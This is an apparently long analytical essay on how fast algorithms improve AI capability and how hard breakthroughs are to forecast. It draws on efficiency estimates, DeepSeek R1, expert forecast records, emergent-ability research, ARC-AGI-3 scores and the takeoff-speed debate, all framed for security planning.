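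The weak point is the extrapolation. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, writes in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, that the extrapolation extends results from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes 25 percent smaller or larger than they had measured, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, even with the LSTM's measured performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed. The total has also changed between versions of the paper, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 6,930. So the 72 percent is a share of an uncertain total, which also leaves out most improvements in training data. The evidence for the widening gap is stronger, because the gap appeared within the range they tested.

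Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the same evidence, which is that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for methods that get more out of small training runs. The evidence comes from a period in which compute always grew, so it can't show which explanation is right, and a government that restricts chips shouldn't count on algorithmic progress slowing as well.

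### Reasoning models

The most recent widely recognised breakthrough came in late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model". OpenAI probably built it by further training an earlier model, GPT-4o. It used worked examples of reasoning and then reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever steps tend to lead to a good answer. o1 writes out intermediate steps before it answers and can use more compute on harder questions.

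Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed in pre-training, the initial stage of learning to predict the next word, to match o1. The paper fits an S-shaped curve to the test scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models and finds the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score. On a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training compute. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates range from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of around 10. The extra training for reasoning probably increased training compute by less than 20 percent.

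But part of a reasoning model's gain comes from longer thinking, which users pay for with every query. The same study separated this part from the gain due to training by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. About half of the gain came from the training and half from longer thinking, which made the output 10 to 20 times longer. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models now keep improving when they think for far longer than they ever did on one task in training. For those models, the size of the gain also depends on how much the user is willing to spend.

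The gain also varied by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning helped a lot with competition mathematics and hardly at all with fiction or guessing where someone took a photograph. One likely reason is that a computer can check a mathematical answer and use the result as a training signal. It can also check whether an exploit works.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay, goes further and counts this kind of training among the changes that nobody can really quantify as "efficiency". This view has some merit, because a 100-fold gain would represent a pre-training run that nobody could carry out with the text available. For security, a list of the new tasks a model can do is more useful than the multiplier.

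Reasoning models may have sped up AI progress more broadly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on its index of many benchmarks rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. This acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, although its estimated start is some months before the release of o1.

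### Estimates of yearly progress

Published estimates differ widely on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold a year, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about 6-fold for modern models, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites 3- to 60-fold.

The low end of the estimates comes from controlled experiments. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two savings overlapped, so the combined factor was about 15, or 1.57 a year.

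The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For each level of capability, the author tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach it so far, measured how fast that minimum fell, and took a weighted average of these rates.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Fall in required compute per year |
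|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | public methods and data in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | designs and training methods, extrapolated to large models, 2012–2023 | about 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 231 published models, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Epoch AI | best guess for all training, including reasoning | about 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | cheapest model to reach each capability level | about 60-fold |

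These numbers partly measure different things. Someone who wants to match an existing model can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities for about 3 percent of its training compute. Analysts usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency. It reduces the compute needed to catch up, but doesn't necessarily help anyone build the first model at a new level of capability.

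The statistics are also fragile. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving were repeated every month, the saving over a year would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. The formula in Ho's 2024 study assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. He now concedes that this was clearly false and that, on one critic's analysis, true growth could be as much as nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability.

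*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, but the decline reflects cheaper hardware and economic forces as well as better algorithms.

Forecasts of diffusion depend heavily on which figure is used. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, in three years it would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the requirement falls 3-fold a year, 10²³ at 10-fold, and 5 × 10²⁰ at 60-fold. At the 3-fold rate, training would still require thousands of chips, while at the 60-fold rate a single chip could do it in a few weeks. The same uncertainty affects laws that define dangerous models by their training compute. The 60-fold rate may not last three years, and it partly depends on someone else having already trained a stronger model to learn from. Still, a planner worried about imitators should give the catch-up estimates more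 weight than the experiments on small models, which leave out distillation.

### A few large steps or many small ones

When algorithmic progress is measured by next-word prediction at the scale of 2023 training runs, the evidence suggests that it came in a few large steps, the transformer being by far the largest. The transformer's lead is much smaller in small training runs. In Patel and Han's experiments, which cover progress after the transformer, most of the gain came from years of work on filtering and selecting text. Reasoning training then brought another large step, mainly on tasks with checkable answers.

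The balance between compute and algorithmic progress also differs between the leading models and those behind them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, which leaves out reasoning models, finds that the leading models improved mainly because their developers used about 5,000 times more compute. Algorithmic improvements shared across the industry added a factor of 7.5. Among less capable models, the compute needed to reach a modest level of ability fell by as much as 8,000-fold. This drop is hard to reconcile with the less than 100-fold gains that Gundlach and colleagues found in small models, unless much of the difference comes from better data, distillation and techniques particular to one developer or model.

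Even the transformer's gain came gradually. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage was about 8-fold in very small models and 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and that it kept growing as developers trained larger models. A single invention can therefore look like years of steady progress. Developers can forecast a method's gains only after it exists, by training it at several sizes, measuring how its performance improves with compute, and estimating what it will do with ten times as much.

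## Why algorithmic breakthroughs are hard to foresee

Researchers can't test a method before it exists, and the philosopher Karl Popper thought this limit on foresight was a matter of logic. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict the course of history. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, so no such method can predict the course of history.

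An article on Mises Wire, the website of a libertarian economics institute, calls the claim about knowledge the key step. The claim is especially convincing for algorithms, because anyone who could describe next year's training method in enough detail to program it would already have the method. A bridge, by contrast, still has to be built after an engineer has described it in full.

Popper thought some forecasts were possible despite this. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his preface, where he allows predictions "that certain developments will take place under certain conditions". People can also predict what a method will achieve without knowing how it will work. In 2022, forecasters estimated the probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, without needing to know how to build such an AI.

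Forecasters may be able to predict the rate of discovery without predicting individual discoveries, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down this year without knowing which ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three estimates nearly agree on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, with halving times of 6 to 8 months. The fastest, about 4-fold a year, is a guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025).

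MIRI's range of 16- to 60-fold a year for catching up with an existing capability implies a halving every two to three months. AI has had very few methods as important as the transformer, whereas insurers can estimate fire risk from many past fires.

### What outsiders can see

A new method can take very little compute to develop. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Nine of them took a negligible amount. Some of these were faster ways to do a mathematically equivalent calculation, so developers didn't need a long training run to check that the result would be the same. Testing them at scale still took a lot of hardware, but only briefly.

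Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, even if they are as strict as the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or eight Nvidia H100 chips, which fit in one server.

Using a method at full scale is harder to hide. Amodei thinks a country can conceal $1 billion of spending on chips, but that $10 billion would be difficult. Barnett found that the compute behind the more demanding innovations doubles each year, which may make future research easier to notice. Developers also publish many of their ideas, which is how Barnett could compile his list.

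But this also limits what we can learn about secrecy from his list. Meta and DeepSeek released both models and described how they had made them, so the list could not include a method that a company or government kept secret. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that other countries would try to keep any strategically useful breakthrough secret. The absence of public announcements does not reassure them.

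People can overlook even a published method, because some gains look modest in a small test. A company will run larger tests only if it thinks the method is worth the expense. DeepSeek-V3 relied partly on "mixture of experts", an existing technique that uses only part of the network for each word. Amodei credits DeepSeek's engineers with pushing the technique further than anyone had before.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning was easier to spot. In early 2025, Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains if the developer started from a strong pre-trained model. So this obstacle to foresight applies only to some methods.

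### Rutherford, Szilard and past rates

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read the next day's report in *The Times* and was annoyed. By his own account, he was waiting to cross Southampton Row in London when he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, which could split further atoms, and so on. He applied for a patent in 1934.

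Szilard told this story decades later, and his recollections don't firmly establish that he had the idea within a day of the speech, as popular versions often claim. Rutherford's public dismissal may not have been his full view, since the official Maurice Hankey later recalled that Rutherford had privately advised the government to keep an eye on nuclear research. Szilard also had no working method in 1933. He did not know which element would sustain the reaction, and chemists in Berlin did not split uranium until December 1938.

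People often use the story to show that experts extrapolate too much from the past. Rutherford's reasoning was sound for the process he knew, in which physicists fired protons at atoms and most missed, so the experiment used far more energy than it released. His mistake was to assume that no better process was possible.

Generous and colleagues give more recent examples. They imagine an analyst in 2010 or 2015 who forecasts progress from the rates of the time. In a regular competition to predict the shapes of proteins, accuracy on the most complex ones rose from about 14 percent in 1994 to 32 percent in 2016. At that rate, the accuracy of the AI program AlphaFold would have arrived in the 2070s. FourCastNet, an AI weather model, reportedly ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, faster hardware alone takes this long to match it:

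log₂(45,000) × 1.5 years ≈ 23 years

On that basis, the same speed would be reached in about 2045. In materials science, AI identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken 160 years at the earlier rate of 2,500 a year.

Generous and colleagues picked these cases because AI had succeeded in them, so the cases can't show how often an analyst who trusted past rates would have been wrong. The weather example also leaves out any improvement in traditional simulation software.

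Past rates are often the best guide available. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction, for a forecasting tournament. When *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* was published, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the whole group's forecasts was much more accurate than individuals were, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Simple rules do well on such questions, but they fail when an unlikely event such as an algorithmic breakthrough does happen.

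### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. Investors reacted on January 27, when shares of Nvidia, whose chips power most of the AI industry, fell by about 17 percent. BNN Bloomberg ran the headline *Nvidia's $589 Billion DeepSeek Rout Is Largest in Market History*. At midday, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), the chip-maker Broadcom was down 16 percent and the Nasdaq index more than 3 percent, although Meta had gained. Berger (2025) estimated that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang lost $20.1 billion that day. The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's arrival a "Sputnik moment".

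The $5.6 million that DeepSeek claimed to have spent, a figure that alarmed investors for being so low, was the training cost of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. V3 had already been public for about a month. Amodei considers V3 the real innovation and says that Anthropic took notice when it came out. In September 2024, OpenAI had already shown what reasoning training could do. DeepSeek had also published its methods as it went along. *The DeepSeek Series* traces the same aim, building ever larger models at minimal cost, through four DeepSeek papers, ending with R1's.

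A Hoover Institution summary of Langan Riekhof and Lin's paper says that R1 had been visible for months in Chinese academic papers, patents and commercial activity, and blames policymakers for a failure of imagination and engagement. That criticism seems fair for V3, which anyone could download. It is less clear whether someone reading Chinese AI papers in mid-2024 would have picked out DeepSeek, because the summary does not count the other labs whose work looked promising and led to nothing.

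Amodei told ChinaTalk, an interview programme and newsletter, that the people who misread the event had not been following the technology. He said they noticed it because the company was Chinese, and perhaps connected its low price with a stereotype about cheap Chinese goods.

His case that V3's efficiency was on trend rests on a short calculation. If training costs for a given capability fall about 4-fold a year, a model should cost a quarter as much as an equally good one from a year earlier. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models, by an amount equivalent to a factor of 2 in cost. So the expected cost was:

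cost on trend = cost of the older model ÷ (4 × 2)

Amodei said only that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If Sonnet cost about $45 million, eight times DeepSeek's figure, V3 was on trend, and if it cost $25 million, V3 was more expensive than the trend would predict.

Whether V3 was ahead of trend depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. At the 1.57-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han measured in small models, a model like V3 should have cost about a third as much as Sonnet, so a cost of one-eighth would have been well ahead of trend. At MIRI's rates, V3 would have been far behind trend. Amodei had reasons to play down the achievement, since he runs a competitor and wrote the essay to defend American limits on chip exports to China.

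Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* supports part of his account. Some people doubted that V3 had used only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because it performed so well. A version of Llama 3 used about twice as much compute and did significantly worse, which Epoch AI attributes to design improvements that the Llama model lacked. DeepSeek may still have been a large operation, despite the low cost of the final training run. Press reports credited it with 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, though Amodei could not confirm this.

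A commenter on a repost of Dario Amodei's essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, objects that Amodei ignored the most novel part of DeepSeek's work, R1-Zero. DeepSeek described this model alongside R1, and it learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first studying worked examples. The ARC Prize team, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, called it "significantly more important than R1". The commenter asks whether the big laboratories already knew that this would work. If they did, R1-Zero only made their discovery public, but outsiders had no way to tell.

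V3's cost may therefore have been predictable. It was harder to predict where the model would come from, and Amodei thinks its origin was the important change. He says a Chinese company had never before been the first to show the expected fall in costs.

### The record of expert forecasts

Several projects have asked for dated numerical forecasts of AI progress, so the errors are easy to measure. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of scores on MATH, a set of math contest problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. He published the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, and describes one round in *What Experts and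 Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* and another in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| What people forecast | When | Median forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | Aug–Sept 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Steinhardt |
| MMLU score, June 2022 | Aug–Sept 2021 | 57.1% | about 68% | Steinhardt |
| Price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | 2022 | $3.50/kg (experts), $4.50/kg (superforecasters) | $7.50/kg | Forecasting Research Institute |
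| CO₂ captured directly from air, 2024 | 2022 | 600,000 t (experts), 320,000 t (superforecasters) | 10,000 t | Forecasting Research Institute |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), end of 2025 | about the start of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | about the start of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | about the start of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
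| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming), 2026 | Nov–Dec 2025 | 14% (experts) | at least 33% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Longest task done with 80% success, end of 2026 | Apr–May 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3 h 6 min by May 8, 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |

The first MATH forecast greatly underestimated progress. The best program solved 6.9 percent of the problems when the contest opened, and Steinhardt thought the forecasters expected too much progress. He also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. The group gave about a one-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would be above 50.3 percent, but a program reached that score by mid-2022.

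Nearly all of the jump came from one model, Minerva, whose result Google published on June 30, 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published it a day later, the best score would have been about 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high.

Forecasters did better once they had seen the jump. In July 2022, Steinhardt forecast the MATH result a year ahead, and the actual figure, 69.6 percent, was slightly below his median (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). Progress was also slower than forecasters had expected on another subject of the original contest, recognising images altered to fool a program.

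In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters assigned a 9.3 percent probability to the score that AI later reached on the MATH benchmark, and experts assigned 21.4 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had assigned 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent. Both groups were far too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not cautious about technology in general.

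Epoch AI's respondents came much closer on most AI tests, although they underestimated progress in a cybersecurity competition by 20 percentage points. The survey reached them mainly through an AI newsletter and social media, and half expected AI to be able to do every human task by 2030, so they were not typical forecasters. Their results suggest that people who take the recent trend seriously can forecast test scores a year ahead fairly well. They were worse at predicting effects outside the tests. They underestimated revenue, which was almost twice their forecast, and overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2 percent when the figure was about 0.6 percent.

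Experts again underestimated progress in the 2026 findings. On LiveCodeBench, the median expert expected the best score to reach 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent after the survey closed. However, the benchmark's problems change over time, and the Forecasting Research Institute warns that scores on later sets may be lower, although the forecasting question must now resolve at 33 percent or more.

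The set was also small. According to a comment on the results, GPT-5.2 solved 5 of 15 problems, while the previous leaders had solved one each, for a total of three. If the 15 problems are treated as a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's true success rate is about 12 to 62 percent, which includes 14 percent. The forecast was wrong about the score, but the result is weak evidence of how much better the model was.

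The last forecast in the table is for the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When the survey opened, the best 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR added Claude Mythos Preview at just over 3 hours, close to what experts expected for the end of the year. The year is not over, so this forecast may still prove too low. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar experience for another forecaster, whose mid-January forecast of the year's 50 percent time horizon already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

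### Rates, bottlenecks and dates

How much a planner can do with a forecast rate depends on the size of the steps behind it. Amodei says that leading AI companies often find improvements worth about 1.2-fold in compute, sometimes 2-fold, and every once in a while 10-fold. Suppose that progress averages 4-fold a year and that all steps are the same size. The number of steps needed each year is:

steps per year = ln(4) ÷ ln(gain per step)

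Suppose algorithmic advances arrive independently at random times and compound to an average gain of about 4-fold a year. If each advance is a 1.2-fold step, there will be about 7.6 steps in an average year. The yearly gain will be between about 2.5- and 6.2-fold in roughly three years out of four, and a year without progress will almost never happen. If each advance is a 10-fold step, there will be only about 0.6 steps in an average year, so more than half of all years will bring no progress and about one in eight will bring a gain of 100-fold or more. The long-run average is the same in both cases, but it is a useful guide to next year's gain only when the steps are small. Real progress mixes small and large steps.

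Forecasters can also name directions that progress might take. In 2022, Steinhardt listed possible sources of improvement on the MATH benchmark, and most of them materialised within the year. But he forgot that larger models would also train on more text, and he could not tell from his list which developer would combine the improvements.

*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that near-term AI developments are very uncertain, but that their long-term order is more predictable because some capabilities depend on others. For example, it predicts that provably secure software will come before large gains in manufacturing, since manufacturing systems are harder to develop. It is reasonable to plan around this order, but a new algorithm may remove a bottleneck that the forecast relies on. The same essay notes that new methods have already undermined predictions based on a shortage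 of computing hardware.

The people working on an advance usually know much more than outsiders about when it will arrive and how large it will be. One participant in the 2022 tournament declined to forecast the MMLU score because he already knew how well GPT-4 had done, many months before the public did.

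## Steady progress with sudden effects, and progress that itself jumps

When a new model can do something its predecessor could not, its underlying ability may have improved at the usual pace and crossed a threshold, or the ability itself may have jumped ahead of its trend. Measuring the distance to the threshold helps security planners in the first case, but falsely reassures them in the second because one new model can cover the whole distance.

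### A task of 32 steps

Suppose a program has to complete 32 steps in a row, and a failure at any step ruins the task. If every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, then:

overall success = p³²

| Success rate per step | Chance that all 32 steps succeed | Number of steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% | 7 |
| 95% | 19.4% | 14 |
| 97% | 37.7% | 23 |
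| 99% | 72.5% | 69 |

Going from 95 to 99 percent looks like a minor improvement in tests of single steps, but it raises the program's success rate on the whole task from one in five to almost three in four. The last column gives the length of task the program finishes half the time, calculated as ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p). Cutting the error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent makes that length about ten times greater, so a model's time horizon can grow very fast while its scores on short tasks rise slowly.

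The assumption of independence is often wrong, because steps can succeed or fail for a shared reason, such as whether the software is familiar to the model. A model that averages 95 percent per step might manage 100 percent on familiar systems and 90 percent on unfamiliar ones. If half its tasks are of each kind, it completes about 52 percent of them, far more than the 19 percent in the table.

One very hard step has the opposite effect. With 31 steps at 99.9 percent and one at 5 percent, the average is 97 percent per step, but the program completes the task only about 5 percent of the time. Improving the easy steps barely raises that success rate, while a method that solves the hard step makes it jump suddenly.

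The formula also leaves out recovery from mistakes. If the program notices a failed step and retries it once with the same odds, a 90 percent step succeeds 99 percent of the time, and overall success rises from 3.4 to 72.5 percent. This requires a better error check in the surrounding software, but no new model. An attacker who can restart the whole task needs less reliability. Twenty independent attempts at 3.4 percent give about an even chance that at least one works, provided the failures don't alert the defender.

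### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued for years about whether language models show this kind of threshold or something stranger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They accepted that larger models get predictably better at many tasks, but held that emergent abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models.

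In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied that the scoring produced most of the jumps. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, they found that over 92 percent of apparent cases of emergence occurred under two scoring rules that give no partial credit. A long sum scored this way is a small version of the 32-step task, since one wrong digit loses the point. When they instead counted how many corrections each answer needed, the same models improved smoothly.

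Later work didn't settle the matter entirely in their favour. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their error at next-word prediction instead of by their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until that error fell below a certain value, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. In some cases, they could then predict whether it would appear in models without that extra training that used up to four times as much compute. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes the improvements as abrupt and hard to foresee from smaller models.

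All-or-nothing scoring is often right for security, because an exploit that is nine-tenths finished does not work. Schaeffer's result is still useful to defenders. If partial progress rises smoothly, they can measure it and see that the threshold is approaching, as long as they chose the right thing to measure before the ability arrived.

### One test and a composite index

Over the same six months of 2026, AI progress looked very different on a single test than on a broad index. The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a solution, and people can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 percent on the setup ARC Prize uses to compare developers on equal terms, and called the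 result a "step-function change" in what leading models can do.

There was at least one stage in between. ARC Prize had verified a score of about 30 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on July 24. To see whether these three scores could come from steady progress, one can convert them to log odds:

log odds = ln(score ÷ (100 − score))

On this scale, equal steps produce the S-shaped curve that test scores usually follow, slow near 0, fast in the middle and slow again near 100. The March score converts to −5.3 and Astra's to +0.5. A straight line between them predicts a score of 27 to 32 percent on July 24, depending on which day in March the line starts, and Claude Opus 5 scored within that range. Three points from different developers can't prove that the underlying progress was steady, and a score as low as 0.5 percent is an unreliable starting point for a line. But the jump from near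 zero to almost two-thirds doesn't by itself show a break in trend.

The games may also have their own thresholds. Before the test came out, ARC Prize expected models to need many more moves than people, even in games they solved. It found a more binary pattern, in which a model that understands a game's rules usually plays about as efficiently as a person. With more help from its software, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

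Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines several dozen benchmarks into one scale, moved much less. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The record was 158.6 in early March 2026, and Epoch AI later scored Astra at 167. That is a rise of 8.4 points in six months, compared with about 7 at the earlier pace. The extra 1.4 points equal about five weeks of progress and are smaller than the margin of error on a typical model's score.

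A composite score tends to be smooth because models reach the steep part of the curve on different tests at different times, so it can hide a real jump in one ability. A logarithmic scale also makes growth look steadier. When Epoch AI tests whether progress has sped up, it takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so steady progress means a constant doubling time. A time horizon that doubles every six months is a straight line on that scale, but it grows 16-fold during a two-year lead time.

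A planner needs both kinds of measure. The index is better evidence about whether AI progress in general has broken its trend, and in 2026 it showed no clear break. But it does not show which abilities have just crossed a threshold, and defenders have to deal with those abilities.

### Overhang

Astra's score also depended on the software around it. In the setup that gave 62.7 percent, the model carried forward only the notes it wrote. In a second setup, the same model could keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories, and it scored 99.9 percent. On games it solved in both setups, Astra also used about half as much text in the second.

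This is a small example of an overhang, a stock of unused compute, data or existing models that a new method can exploit at once. The size of the resulting jump depends as much on the size of the stock as on the size of the discovery. Reasoning training, for example, drew on the strong pre-trained models that developers already had.

Compute can form an overhang in the same way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of its models, while the rest went into experiments. Suppose a company in that position finds a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 and moves all its research chips to one training run. Its effective compute for that run rises 100-fold without a single purchase. At the recent growth rate of about 4.1-fold a year, buying that increase would have taken:

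ln(100) ÷ ln(4.1) ≈ 3.3 years

In practice, no company would stop every experiment, and a very different method might run badly on chips that suit today's models. The effect also happens only once, because after the stock of chips is in use, further progress has to wait for new chips or new ideas. But someone who estimates a company's next model from its latest purchases would miss the first 100-fold step.

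### The case for a single insight

Overhangs are central to the argument that progress itself could jump. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has made this argument since the 2000s, drawing mainly on human evolution. Human brains are a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have a broadly similar structure, yet only humans have built rockets. He infers that a modest change to the design of a mind can have enormous effects, and that a small group could come across such a change in AI before anyone else was ready.

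Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like a brain, set out a more specific version in 2025. He believes that language models will never run a large business or a research programme by themselves, however much developers improve them. The human cortex, by contrast, appears to use roughly the same learning method throughout, and nobody yet knows what that method is. He expects someone to find it or something like it, and guesses that the resulting AI could learn from scratch on hardware comparable to one gaming graphics card. He thinks it might take 30 person-years of research or less, and zero to two calendar years, to get from the first clearly important version to one far beyond human ability.

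If he is right, tens of thousands of people could train such a system, and watching data centres would help very little. His scenario does not depend on AI improving itself, because the discovery alone would produce most of the jump in capability.

The brain shows that better learning methods than today's are possible. It is much less clear that such a method must be simple. Byrnes correctly argues that the brain's design has to fit in the human genome, but the genome's three billion letters, at two bits each, come to about 750 megabytes, which is enough for a very complicated program. People with modern brains lived for well over 200,000 years before anyone farmed, so much of what separates humans from chimpanzees had to accumulate through language and teaching. An AI that thinks quickly and copies what it learns could accumulate knowledge much faster, though.

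Byrnes's estimates of hardware and effort rest on his own judgment about how the brain computes. Some indirect evidence against him is that several alternatives to the transformer have roughly matched it without clearly beating it. This could mean that the remaining gains from better designs are small, but it could equally mean that these designs share a limit because they all learn by imitating human text, as Byrnes argues.

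Byrnes concedes that a very profitable technology seldom makes a sudden leap that could have happened many years earlier, though his exceptions include the wheeled suitcase and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The historical rate of about one large jump per thousand years of a trend also suggests that such leaps are rare. Smooth progress in language models doesn't count against his view, because he expects the jump to come from something else. Current data therefore can't easily refute his view, and can't support it either, but people can check his claim about what language models will never do.

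### The case for competitors and precursors

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky on these questions in 2008. He argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and that a mind needs a lot of useful knowledge as well as a good design. He thought a single team would be unlikely to find all of this before the rest of the world, and would gain more by trading with others than by working alone.

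In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous effect on the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect, because many people are looking for profitable uses. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He also argued that the chimpanzee comparison gives little reason to expect a similar jump in AI. Evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to build a civilisation, so that ability could appear suddenly once selection happened to favour it, whereas AI companies constantly select for useful abilities.

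The premise about competitors holds well for language models. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI had first passed that level in March, so one of the strongest challengers was a little over four months behind. A company with a lead that short has trouble surprising the whole industry, but it can still surprise a hospital that needs two years to replace its equipment.

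The premise is much weaker for a neglected method. Competitors improve what already earns money or clearly will, and a new approach may earn nothing until it does something that language models can't. If that happens late in its development, few people will have been competing to improve it before then.

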